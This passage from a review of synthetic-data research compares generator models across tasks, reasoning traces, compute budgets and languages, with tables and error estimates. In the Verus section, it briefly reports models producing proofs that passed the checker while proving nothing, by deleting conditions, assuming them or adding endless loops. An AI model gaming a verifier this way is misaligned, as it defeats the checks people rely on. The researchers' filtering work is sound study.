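In the other case, the original generator was GPT-4V, which could see the images, and Gemma again had only labels and extracted text. Gemma's data raised the student's average by 3.6 points and GPT-4V's by 2.5. This lead came entirely from ChartQA, a test of reading charts. Without ChartQA, the gains were 2.0 points with Gemma's data and 2.2 with GPT-4V's. Gemma's source material included questions and answers from the ChartQA data set itself, which may explain its lead on that test.

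### Four generators and 454 test items

Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, compared generators on the much narrower task of naming the fallacy in a misleading health claim. For example, someone might claim that immunity to COVID-19 lasts for years because a study found immune cells in the blood of recovered patients. The generator wrote new examples using a claim, passages from the scientific article behind it, some real examples of fallacies and a list of nine fallacy categories. The researchers then trained Phi-4 to name the category.

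| Generator | Student's accuracy | Student's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| o3 | 73.1% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 65.3% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.4% | 70.5% |

All four generators helped, and their accuracies lie within 3.3 points of one another. But the test has only 454 items, so the best and worst students differ by just 15 answers. A rough standard error for the difference between two students is

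$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is their typical accuracy and $n$ is the number of test items. With $p$ at 0.75 and $n$ at 454, the standard error is 2.9 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice as far on either side, so the true difference between GPT-5 and o3 could be anything from a small advantage for o3 to almost nine points in favor of GPT-5. The formula slightly overstates the error, because both students answered the same items. It also leaves out the element of chance in generating the data and training the student, which can be large. With o4-mini as the generator, increasing the data from 2,344 to 2,984 examples lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 71.1 percent, a bigger change than any gap between generators. Poliakov and Shvai report only one run for each setting, so this drop may be mostly chance.

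The generators differ more on macro-F1, where their scores span more than eight points. F1 combines how many of a category's cases the student finds with how often it is right when it names that category, and macro-F1 is the average over all nine categories. Rare categories count as much as common ones, so macro-F1 can reveal weaknesses that accuracy hides. It is also noisier, because one category has only six test items but determines a ninth of the score. The researchers chose GPT-5 for its higher scores, but the experiment is too small to show that GPT-5 is better or that the four generators are equal.

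### The same ranking can hide different scores

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) presents Simula, a method that needs no source text. A model divides a subject into a tree of topics, combines topics from different branches and writes a prompt for each combination. It makes some prompts harder, answers them and checks the results. In the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash did all this, and the student was Gemma 3 4B.

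The researchers repeated one experiment, on multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, with the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B as the generator. They made data sets of 4,000 to 84,000 examples. Students trained on data from the full method again did better than those trained on data from simpler versions.

This result is about the method and doesn't show whether the two generators were equally good. Suppose a student trained on one generator's data scores 60 percent with the simple version of the method and 65 with the full version, while a student trained on the other generator's data scores 50 and 55. The full version is five points better with either generator, but the first generator is ten points better with either version. To compare the generators, one would have to compare the students' scores for the same version of the method and the same amount of data. The paper shows the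 two sets of scores in separate charts and discusses only the trends, so it doesn't support calling the generators equal.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the generator's ability does matter. On a task of classifying software vulnerabilities, the student improved from 40 to 65 percent and then leveled off, not far below the generator's 70 percent. On law exam questions, which Gemini answered correctly only 57 percent of the time, the checking step rejected 61 percent of the generated examples, compared with 2 to 9 percent on the other tasks. On school mathematics, where Gemini scored 88 percent, students learned more from hard examples than from easy ones, but on the law questions, adding more examples helped only if they were easy. Davidson and colleagues expect the data to improve as generators do.

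### The same generators can matter on one task and not on another

Han, Liu and Huang (2025), in *Attributes as Textual Genes*, used the same four generators and method on eight data sets. To write a new example, the generator combines features of two real ones, such as the sentence structure of one and the tone of the other, and changes some of the remaining features. The students were RoBERTa-base and T5-large, two small, older models that are not chat assistants. The table gives F1 scores for the first six data sets and ROUGE-L for the two summarization sets, each averaged over three runs.

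| Data set | Task | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Topics of news stories | 80.8 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 5.9 |
| StackExchange | Topics of forum posts | 55.2 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 5.4 |
| ChemProt | Relations between chemicals and proteins | 75.3 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 81.6 | 6.3 |
| DDI | Interactions between drugs | 62.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 70.6 | 8.4 |
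| SemEval | Relations between nouns | 66.1 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 12.8 |
| CoNLL04 | Relations between people, places and organizations | 73.4 | 72.8 | 67.5 | 85.3 | 17.8 |
| SciTLDR | Summaries of scientific papers | 27.3 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 2.2 |
| MeQSum | Summaries of health questions | 27.6 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 27.2 | 1.7 |

The choice of generator mattered most for the four tasks about relations, where the generator has to write a sentence that expresses a particular relation, such as a person working for an organization. If the sentence expresses a different relation, the student learns a wrong label, which may be why the strongest generator did best on all four tasks. On forum posts the order was reversed, with Phi-4 first and GPT-4o last.

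The choice of generator seems to matter least for summarization, but ROUGE-L is an insensitive measure. On SciTLDR, a student trained on the real data scored only 29.6, and students trained on data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o scored 4.0 and 1.8 points lower. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o therefore closed more than half of the gap to real data, though it raised the score by only 2.2 points.

The prompt can also change which generator looks best. When Han and colleagues replaced their own method with a simple prompt on CoNLL04, GPT-3.5 went from last place to first, scoring 76.9 against GPT-4o's 71.2.

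Three runs are enough to confirm the largest differences here but not the smaller ones. On DDI, GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-70B by 1.9 points, while the standard deviations between runs were 3.6 and 3.0. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.6^2 + 3.0^2}{3}} \approx 2.7$$

so a lead of 1.9 could easily be chance. The researchers would need about 24 runs for each generator to bring the standard error down to half the lead. With so few runs, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

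### What the cases with small effects have in common

The choice of generator most plausibly matters little when a source supplies the facts. In these studies, web pages, image labels and scientific articles supplied information that the generator would otherwise have had to recall from memory. However, most of the models compared were capable, which could also explain the results. None of these studies ran a better test, in which the same strong and weak generators would write data on the same subjects with and without the source.

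The choice of generator can matter even when the task is narrow. The largest differences appeared on CoNLL04, which has only five categories. A narrow task does limit what a student can pick up from its generator, since a student that answers with one of nine category names cannot copy its generator's prose.

Filtering could also make generators look more alike, since in *CuratorKIT* it helped the smallest generator's data more than the largest one's. But filters make mistakes. Simula's checking step has the model judge separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect. When Davidson and colleagues tried it on Gemini's answers to college-level questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, 89 percent of the accepted answers were right, but so were 67 percent of the rejected ones. The filter in *Instructify* caught five of the seven bad turns in a check of 30 conversation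 turns. Filters also can't add the difficult examples that a weak generator fails to write.

The generators must also be capable enough for the task. Models with three to eight billion parameters seem to be enough for rewriting web pages, but even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable model, was not good enough at writing law exam questions. Developers can often detect a weak generator before they train a student, because a filter that rejects most of the examples, as Simula's did for law, is a sign that the generator is too weak.

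## Does the answer change for reasoning and code?

Choosing a stronger generator is no safer for mathematics and code than for chat, and the effects can be much larger. In one experiment, switching to a stronger generator raised a student's success rate from 15 to 39 percent. In another, training on a strong generator's data cut a student's score from 19 to 9 percent. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the student could already reason well and whether the generator could solve the problems.

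Reasoning data differs from chat data in two main ways. First, the responses contain reasoning traces, the written working that a model produces before its answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, with many phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively," and the student model learns to reproduce all of it. Second, a program can often check the answer against a key, run the code on test cases or verify a proof, so developers can throw out wrong examples without relying on an LLM judge.

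### Does removing wrong answers help?

Filtering out wrong answers brought little benefit in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of them. Over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, the student averaged 41.6 percent when those answers were chosen at random and 40.0 percent when a GPT model had verified them. No filter beat random selection for mathematics. In code and science, the best filters did about as well as keeping every answer, so the researchers stopped filtering.

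They don't explain this result. One possible reason is that, as *K2-Horizon* argues, a long solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of correct steps. Another is that a filter mostly removes attempts at hard problems, which may teach the student more than correct answers to easy ones. The verifier was also a language model and will have made mistakes.

Even a strict checker can let bad examples through. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a method of generating training data for Verus, a tool that proves that a program written in Rust meets its specification. Models produced some proofs that Verus accepted even though they proved nothing. Some deleted the conditions they were supposed to prove, some made Verus assume them, and some added an endless loop so that Verus had nothing to check after it. The researchers wrote a separate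 program to reject such proofs, because a student trained on them would produce more and more of them.

### A case where the stronger generator was much better

Verus usually needs hints, called proof annotations, to verify a program. The VeruSyn student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, learned to write them from two kinds of data. The first was 6.9 million programs with proofs, most of them short, written by a Llama model tuned for the purpose. The second was 4,557 examples from the logs of a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These logs include the agent's reasoning, its edits and the error messages it received, and the researchers kept only runs that ended in a valid proof.

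A second version of the logs, made with the cheaper OpenAI model o4-mini, tested how much the generator mattered. The evaluation had 560 tasks from real systems such as a memory allocator and an operating system. A task counted as solved if any of 100 attempts passed Verus. With debugging, the student could make up to 500 more attempts after seeing the errors.

| Student's training data | Solved in 100 attempts | Solved with debugging |
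|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19% |
| Programs with proofs only | 15% | 20% |
| Programs and o4-mini's logs | 15% | 22% |
| Programs and Claude Sonnet 4.5's logs | 39% | 49% |

o4-mini's logs added almost nothing to what the student had already learned from the programs. The likely reason is that o4-mini could rarely do the task. Its own scores on the same test were 15 and 24 percent, while Claude's were 46 and 54 percent. A generator can't demonstrate a proof that it can't find.

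The comparison doesn't give the number of successful runs from each generator, so Claude's advantage may come partly from a larger number of successful runs. The researchers also found that Claude's logs contained more informative reasoning than those of other models they tried, which would give a student more to imitate.

Allowing 100 attempts is reasonable because Verus can check whether a proof is correct, so a user can keep sampling until one passes. Sampling this way cost about 17 cents per task with the student and $8.04 with Claude. However, adding Claude's logs to the training data lowered the student's first-attempt success rate on 150 small algorithmic programs from 57 to 18 percent, though its success rate with 100 attempts fell only from 79 to 75 percent.

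### When the weaker solver writes the better data

When both generators can handle the questions, the better solver often has no advantage as a generator. Guha and colleagues compared three reasoning models by having each answer the same sets of questions. The table shows the student's average score over all eight benchmarks.

| Generator | Trained on code questions | Trained on mathematics questions |
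|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0% | 30.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model overall. It beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on CodeElo, a programming test, and by 23 points on JEEBench, a science test. But QwQ-32B was the better generator. It led by 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 points with mathematics questions, which are about 2.7 and 4.6 times their standard errors. The lead did not hold in every subject. After training on mathematics, the student scored higher on mathematics with QwQ-32B's answers than with DeepSeek-R1's (71.6 percent against 64.8 percent), but lower on code (10.9 percent against 14.9 percent).

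The researchers trained on QwQ-32B's answers without checking them, so its lead can't come from solving more of the problems. QwQ-32B belongs to the same model family as the student, which may have helped. The choice of questions mattered much more than the choice between these two generators. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers, the student's average ranged from 21.6 to 38.8 percent depending on where the code questions came from.

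Several of the same researchers found a larger reversal when they studied agents. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs from each of five generators, then tested each copy on software repair and command-line tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five generators on these benchmarks but was the worst generator. Its student averaged 11.9 percent, while the other four students averaged 16.5 to 18.6 percent. The researchers name GLM-4.7 as the best generator, based on a score that weights each benchmark equally, but in plain averages it was effectively tied with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

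This agrees with Yang and colleagues' terminal experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved tasks in few steps and left its student little to learn from. Raoof and colleagues didn't test that explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they found that longer runs made better training data. The student averaged 19.9 percent when they kept only runs of at least five turns, compared with 18.4 percent when they removed runs that had timed out. The benefit remained when they trained on the same total number of tokens, so it did not come simply from more text.

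### When training makes a reasoning model worse

The students so far had little or no ability at the task before training, but a student that already reasons well can get worse. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* trained Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already trained to reason, on GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 80,000 programming-contest prompts. After nine passes through this data, the student's score on OJBench, a set of contest problems, fell from 18.8 to 8.7 percent. Its scores on three other coding tests fell by 3 to 14 points.

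The researchers blame a clash of styles. GPT-OSS-120B connects its steps with different phrases from Qwen3-8B's, and in training the student has to change its habits throughout a long trace to match them. They argue that this interferes with learning the useful content and makes the student forget what it knew. Compatibility scores and Student-Centric Answer Sampling deal with such mismatches by choosing among finished responses, but the researchers' own method, TESSY, prevents them during writing. It works as follows:

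1. The student begins the response and writes up to 20 tokens, which might start with "Okay, let's see. For example."
2. A small classifier finds where the connecting phrases end, and the program deletes everything after that point.
3. The generator continues with up to 20 tokens of problem-solving. A second classifier cuts its text where a connecting phrase begins. If there is none, the generator writes another 20 tokens.
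4. The two models take turns until the reasoning is complete, and the student then writes the final answer alone.

GPT-OSS-120B still generated about 78 percent of the tokens. Training on these joint responses raised Qwen3-8B's score on OJBench to 25.4 percent, almost 17 points higher than the score from training on GPT-OSS-120B's own responses. It also raised the other three coding scores by 6 to 11 points over their starting values.

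The researchers tried other ways of dividing the work, and their results give a better idea of what caused the damage.

| Who wrote the reasoning | Who wrote the final answer | Student's OJBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | No further training | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 8.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-8B | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% |
| Both in turn | GPT-OSS-120B | 11.9% |
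| Both in turn | Qwen3-8B | 25.4% |

Alternating the reasoning and leaving the final answer to the student helped only when combined. The final answer contains the finished program, so the mismatch must involve more than connecting phrases such as "okay" and "wait." Asking GPT-OSS-120B to imitate Qwen3-8B's style also failed. GPT-OSS-120B's final answers looked right, but the student still lost much of its ability.

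Length may also have contributed. GPT-OSS-120B's responses averaged about 7,600 tokens longer than those the two models wrote together, and the tests limited the student to 40,000 tokens per answer. Under that limit, GPT-OSS-120B scored 11 points lower on OJBench than the pair, and it needed 64,000 tokens to overtake them. A student that copies its long traces might reach the limit before finishing. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the student also got worse when it trained on its own reasoning followed by GPT-OSS-120B's final answers.

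Wrong answers don't seem to be the main cause either. The coding data wasn't filtered for correctness, but in a smaller experiment on science questions the researchers kept only correct responses. Training on GPT-OSS-120B's data still lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 60.2 to 55.1 percent. Training on the joint responses instead raised it to 62.9 percent.

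### The student's starting point

GPT-OSS-120B's responses did help DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is also a reasoning model but had less to forget because its training was less thorough than Qwen3-8B's. They raised its OJBench score from 5.8 to 11.4 percent, and joint responses raised it only slightly more, to 12.5 percent. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained just under two points from GPT-OSS-120B's responses and about 10 from joint ones.

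Training on GPT-OSS-120B's responses improved Qwen3-8B's base model, but only to between 7 and 8 percent on OJBench. The reasoning version scored 8.7 percent after training on the same data, so it lost nearly all of the advantage from its earlier training. This supports the researchers' view that the new data overwrote existing skill. The same data set can therefore look good or bad depending on which version of the student a developer starts from.

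Part of the problem may be that Qwen3-8B had little to learn from this generator. Qwen3-8B was already more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B on the open-source mathematics questions the researchers collected for a further test, so they had to use a different student model.

The mismatch was smaller with some other generators. Joint writing beat the generator's own responses by about 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.1 with Qwen3-235B, which is from the student's own family. A developer who wants to improve a finished reasoning model might therefore try a generator from the same family before building a system for joint writing.

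### Do small students need shorter traces?

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that the best generator depends on the student's size. They trained ten instruction-tuned students on generated answers to problems from MATH's 7,500-problem training set. One comparison was between long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the other was between answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each comparison used only problems that both generators had solved. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

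| Student | Short traces | Long traces | 3B generator | 72B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
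| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. The evidence about generator size is weaker. The paper's abstract says that students of up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from larger generators, but only the three smallest students did worse with the larger generator, and both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better.

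Some of these differences are too small to trust. Two of the five tests, AIME and AMC, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer on either raises a student's average by at least half a point. The 0.8-point gap between the two generators for Qwen2.5-1.5B could come from two problems.

Long traces may hurt small students because the students can't control such long reasoning. In one example, a student trained on long traces repeated itself without stopping. Responses averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces and 576 after training on short ones. Training on a mixture of one long trace for every four short ones brought the average to 1,249 tokens and raised Qwen2.5-3B's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

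Small students may struggle with long traces partly because they lack the mathematical knowledge to follow them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than the general model of the same size. Size can't explain the damage to Qwen3-8B, since students of about that size benefited from long traces in this experiment. The weaker students here probably couldn't make use of long traces, whereas Qwen3-8B was already capable and probably lost behaviors that worked.

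### Comparing generators at equal cost

The comparisons above mostly give each generator the same number of questions or examples. In 2024, before long traces were common, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, argued that a fair comparison should instead give each generator the same amount of computation. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so if solutions are equally long, the number of samples a developer can afford is inversely proportional to the size of the model:

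$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}} \times S_{\text{large}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of solutions per problem and $P$ is the number of parameters. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 2 × 27 billion × 500, or 27 trillion, operations to write a 500-token solution. A model with 9 billion parameters needs 9 trillion, so it can write three solutions with the same compute.

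A smaller model can make up for lower accuracy with extra attempts. Suppose the larger model solves a problem 40 percent of the time and the smaller one 25 percent. If the smaller model's attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. With three tries, it would need an accuracy of only 16 percent to match the larger model's single attempt.

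Bansal and colleagues compared Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B as generators of solutions to MATH problems. They sampled three solutions per problem from the smaller model and one from the larger. The smaller model solved 11 percent more problems and gave 86 percent more distinct correct solutions per problem. In a human check, 7 percent more of its solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A Gemma-7B student trained on the smaller model's data still scored about 6 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the larger model's data.

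When each generator wrote only one solution per problem, the larger model's data was better. The smaller model's advantage therefore came from quantity, unlike QwQ-32B's in *OpenThoughts*, where both generators supplied the same amount of data. Students trained on one correct solution per problem from the smaller model's 30 attempts did better than students trained on data from a single attempt per problem, and students trained on all the correct solutions did better still. Solving more problems and having several solutions to each both seem to help.

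Guha and colleagues also found that, with the total number of science examples fixed, 16 answers to each question gave about the same results as one answer to each of many more questions. A generator that can solve only some of the problems may therefore be less of a handicap than its coverage suggests, provided it can write varied solutions to the ones it solves.

The equal-compute result depends heavily on having an answer key to filter out wrong solutions. Without one, more than 65 percent of the solutions in both Gemma models' data were wrong, and the larger model's data was slightly better. It was still slightly better after a language model filtered the solutions, and about a quarter of those it kept were wrong. Filtering may have mattered so little in *OpenThoughts* because DeepSeek-R1 was a much more accurate generator than the Gemma models.

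A cheaper model can have an even larger advantage when models are compared by price instead of size. Gemini 1.5 Flash cost one thirty-fifth as much per token as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Bansal and colleagues compared 35 solutions per problem from Flash with one from Pro. Flash solved 81 percent of the problems and Pro solved 61 percent, and models trained on Flash's data performed better. Training on only five Flash solutions per problem, at a seventh of Pro's cost, also gave better results than training on Pro's data.

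For current reasoning models, the calculation must include the length of the traces, which can differ by thousands of tokens. If a 9-billion-parameter model writes 1,500 tokens where a 27-billion-parameter one writes 500, each solution takes the same compute, so the smaller model can't generate more solutions on the same compute budget.

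## Which generators work best in languages other than English?

The generator that writes the best English data may not write the best Japanese or Welsh data. Google's Gemma 3 27B has one of the best records across several languages, but its lead over other strong multilingual models depends on how researchers score the results. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, did badly in the same comparison. The choice of generator can matter far more in a language with little text on the web, such as Welsh, than in German.

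### The same two generators in English and Japanese

In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-405B and Gemma-2-27B answer about 450,000 instructions from real users, and then Japanese translations of the same instructions. The table shows the MT-Bench scores of the three student models the researchers trained in both languages.

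| Student | English, Llama's answers | English, Gemma's answers | Japanese, Llama's answers | Japanese, Gemma's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.82 | 6.40 | 5.05 | 5.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.79 | 6.58 | 5.14 | 6.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.10 | 6.92 | 5.40 | 6.39 |

Among students trained in only one language, all four in English did better with Llama's answers, and all five in Japanese did better with Gemma's. The generators' own scores followed the same pattern, with Llama ahead in English (8.33 to 7.89) and Gemma ahead in Japanese (7.10 to 6.79). The generators' skill in the target language may therefore explain the result, although the gaps between the Japanese students (0.6 to 1.35 points) were much larger than the gap between their generators.

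Student models trained on the Japanese data learned to follow instructions but gained little knowledge of Japan. Further pre-training on Japanese text helped more with questions about Japanese history and manners.

### Ten generators in six languages

In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) compared ten generators in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. They generated over 1.4 million examples and trained 240 students, mainly from the base model OLMo 3 7B. In the main experiment, each data set had 10,500 examples, divided equally among three methods. With Generate, the generator creates new instruction-response pairs in the target language. With Translate, it translates an English instruction and then answers it in the target language. With Respond, it answers given instructions in the target language. Generate and Respond are target-language versions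 of two methods in AgoraBench.

The researchers rate each generator with a Polyglot Score, which combines measurements of the data with the student's results. In simplified notation it is

$$\text{score} = z\left(\frac{z(V_I) + z(V_R) + z(-\log(1+\text{PPL})) + z(J)}{4} + \text{PGR}\right)$$

Here $V_I$ and $V_R$ are the variety of the instructions and of the responses, PPL is the base model's perplexity on the responses, and $J$ is an LLM judge's rating from 1 to 5. The function $z$ gives the number of standard deviations a value is above or below the average. PGR is the student's gain relative to a reference model's gain, averaged over three tests, which cover general and cultural knowledge, school mathematics, and choosing the better of two chat responses.

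The table gives each generator's Polyglot Score, averaged over the six languages. The other columns average the students' PGR alone, with and without Arabic.

| Generator | Polyglot Score | Students' PGR | Students' PGR without Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.726 | 95% | 116% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.706 | 110% | 138% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.595 | 72% | 107% |
| Command A | 0.546 | 85% | 152% |
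| Gemma 3 4B | 0.469 | 54% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.461 | 84% | 143% |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.312 | 114% | 105% |
| Granite Micro | 0.304 | 45% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.140 | 45% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.356 | 76% | 108% |

No generator was best in every language. Gemma 3 27B had the highest Polyglot Score in Arabic, Czech and Spanish, GPT-4o mini in German, Aya Expanse in Indonesian and Command A in Japanese. Neither a generator's size nor its average on multilingual benchmarks significantly predicted its score. But only nine of the generators have a known size, so the size test could easily miss a real effect, and within the Gemma family the larger models scored higher.

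Scores also varied widely by language. Every generator scored above zero in German and Spanish, but only Gemma 3 27B did in Arabic. Miranda and colleagues found that scores were higher in languages with a larger share of web text (rank correlation of 0.89, from only six languages). The reference model may explain some of this variation. In German, the students' PGR averaged 250 percent, probably because the reference model had gained little over the base model.

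The best method also depended on the language. The researchers used three of the generators to make separate data sets with each method. For all three, Generate scored highest in German, while Translate or Respond scored highest in Arabic and Indonesian. Some of these margins were tiny, but the difference was large for Aya Expanse in Arabic (0.148 for Translate and −1.349 for Respond).

### Does the ranking hold on student results alone?

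The Polyglot Score includes data quality as well as student results, so a generator can rank high without producing the best students. When generators are ranked on student results alone, Granite 4.0 rises from seventh to first and Gemma 3 12B falls from third to seventh. The rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.49. Miranda and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between their score and one based mainly on student results, but they calculate it over all 60 combinations of generator and language. Large differences between languages can keep that correlation high even if the order of the generators changes within each language.

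Granite ranks first only because of Arabic. Without Arabic, it drops to seventh and Command A leads. Granite's Arabic student had a PGR of 157 percent, while the other nine students all did worse than the base model. Yet Granite's Arabic data looked poor, with the second-lowest judge rating and the second-highest perplexity of the ten.

Extreme results like these weigh heavily on averages, so ranking the students within each language is fairer. Czech is little help because seven of the ten students had exactly the same PGR. Across the other five languages, Gemma 3 27B has the best average rank, 3.4, followed by Command A at 3.8 and Aya Expanse at 4.2. The evidence therefore supports a leading group that includes these three models, but not a clear winner. Llama 3.1 70B has the worst average rank, 8.2, and is ninth or tenth on each of these measures.

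There is still a case for including the data measures, because none of the three tests grades the student's own prose. A student could do well on them and write awkward Arabic. The judge's rating of the data is the only part of the score that directly covers grammar and natural phrasing.

### Can the data predict the student?

According to the paper's abstract, qualities such as varied instructions and fluent responses capture 93.3 percent of the variance in data quality and predict student performance. Like AgoraBench's 93.4 percent, this figure is the share of variance explained in measurements of the data, not in the students' results.

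The researchers fitted a regression on 80 percent of their results to predict student performance from their measurements, then tested it on the rest. It explained about two-thirds of the variation in performance (an R² of 0.664). But differences between languages account for about 72 percent of the variation in the published student averages, so a formula that only detected whether the data was in German or Arabic could do about as well. The result therefore doesn't show that the measurements can identify the best generator for a given language, which is what a developer needs to know.

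### Does it help to match model families?

Miranda and colleagues repeated the comparison in Arabic, German and Indonesian with three more base models as students and two more generators. They ranked the generators for each student, and the rank correlations between students ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, so a generator that worked well for one student usually worked fairly well for the others. The table shows the ranks of five of the 12 generators.

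| Generator | Rank for the student from its own family | Ranks for the other three students |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 6, 7, 7 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 2 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 6, 9, 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 12, 12, 12 |

When a developer doesn't know which generator is best, the researchers recommend choosing one from the same model family as the student. The results for Qwen and OLMo support this advice most clearly. Gemma 3 27B worked well with every student, and matching families barely helped the Llama generators, which were already weak in these languages. Students may learn more easily from a generator in their own family because both models split text into tokens in the same way.

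However, the Polyglot Score includes the student's perplexity on the data, which is likely to be lower for text from a related model. Matching the generator's family to the student's could therefore raise the score without improving the student. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, which avoids this problem, matching made no decisive difference. In Japanese, the Llama student did better with Gemma's answers, and in English, the Gemma student did better with Llama's.

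### A test on Tagalog

Miranda and colleagues then tested their advice on Tagalog, which they had not used in the ranking. They trained Gemma 3 4B on 10,000 examples from each data source and tested it on FilBench, a benchmark for Philippine languages. The model scored 47.2 with public Tagalog data, 47.7 with data from GPT-4o mini and 49.5 with data from Gemma 3 27B. It scored slightly higher with data from Aya Expanse than with data from GPT-4o mini. Increasing the Gemma 3 27B data to 25,000 examples added only 0.2 points.

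The gain from Gemma's data is consistent with family matching, but Gemma also wrote the most fluent Tagalog. A native speaker, one of the researchers, rated 50 examples from each generator without knowing which model had written them. Gemma averaged 4.1 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4o mini and 2.5 for Aya Expanse. Training a student from another family would have helped separate the two explanations.

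### Languages with less training data

*A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators in 11 languages. The generators wrote short example texts for three classification tasks, and the student was XLM-R, a small multilingual classifier. The table shows the student's F1 on recognizing what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as a weather report. Each generator was given ten real examples per category in the target language and then removed bad examples from its own output.

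| Language | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Human-written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.9 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 94.4 |
| Azerbaijani | 82.2 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 91.6 |
| Telugu | 84.9 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 90.6 |
| Swahili | 76.3 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 89.8 |
| Welsh | 61.6 | 76.1 | 70.8 | 79.7 | 91.5 |

The best and worst generators were less than two points apart in German but 18 points apart in Welsh. On this task, the larger model in each family was better in all five languages, but Gemma 3 27B averaged slightly below Gemma 3 4B on the other two tasks.

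Over all tasks and languages, Llama 3 70B scored highest with this prompt, averaging 78.9, while the other three models averaged between 76.5 and 77.7. In *Polyglot Teachers*, by contrast, Gemma was the stronger family, possibly because a short sentence for a classifier is easier to generate than a full chat response. Prompting mattered more than the choice of generator. Averaged over the four models, scores were about five points higher with examples and filtering than with only a description of each category.

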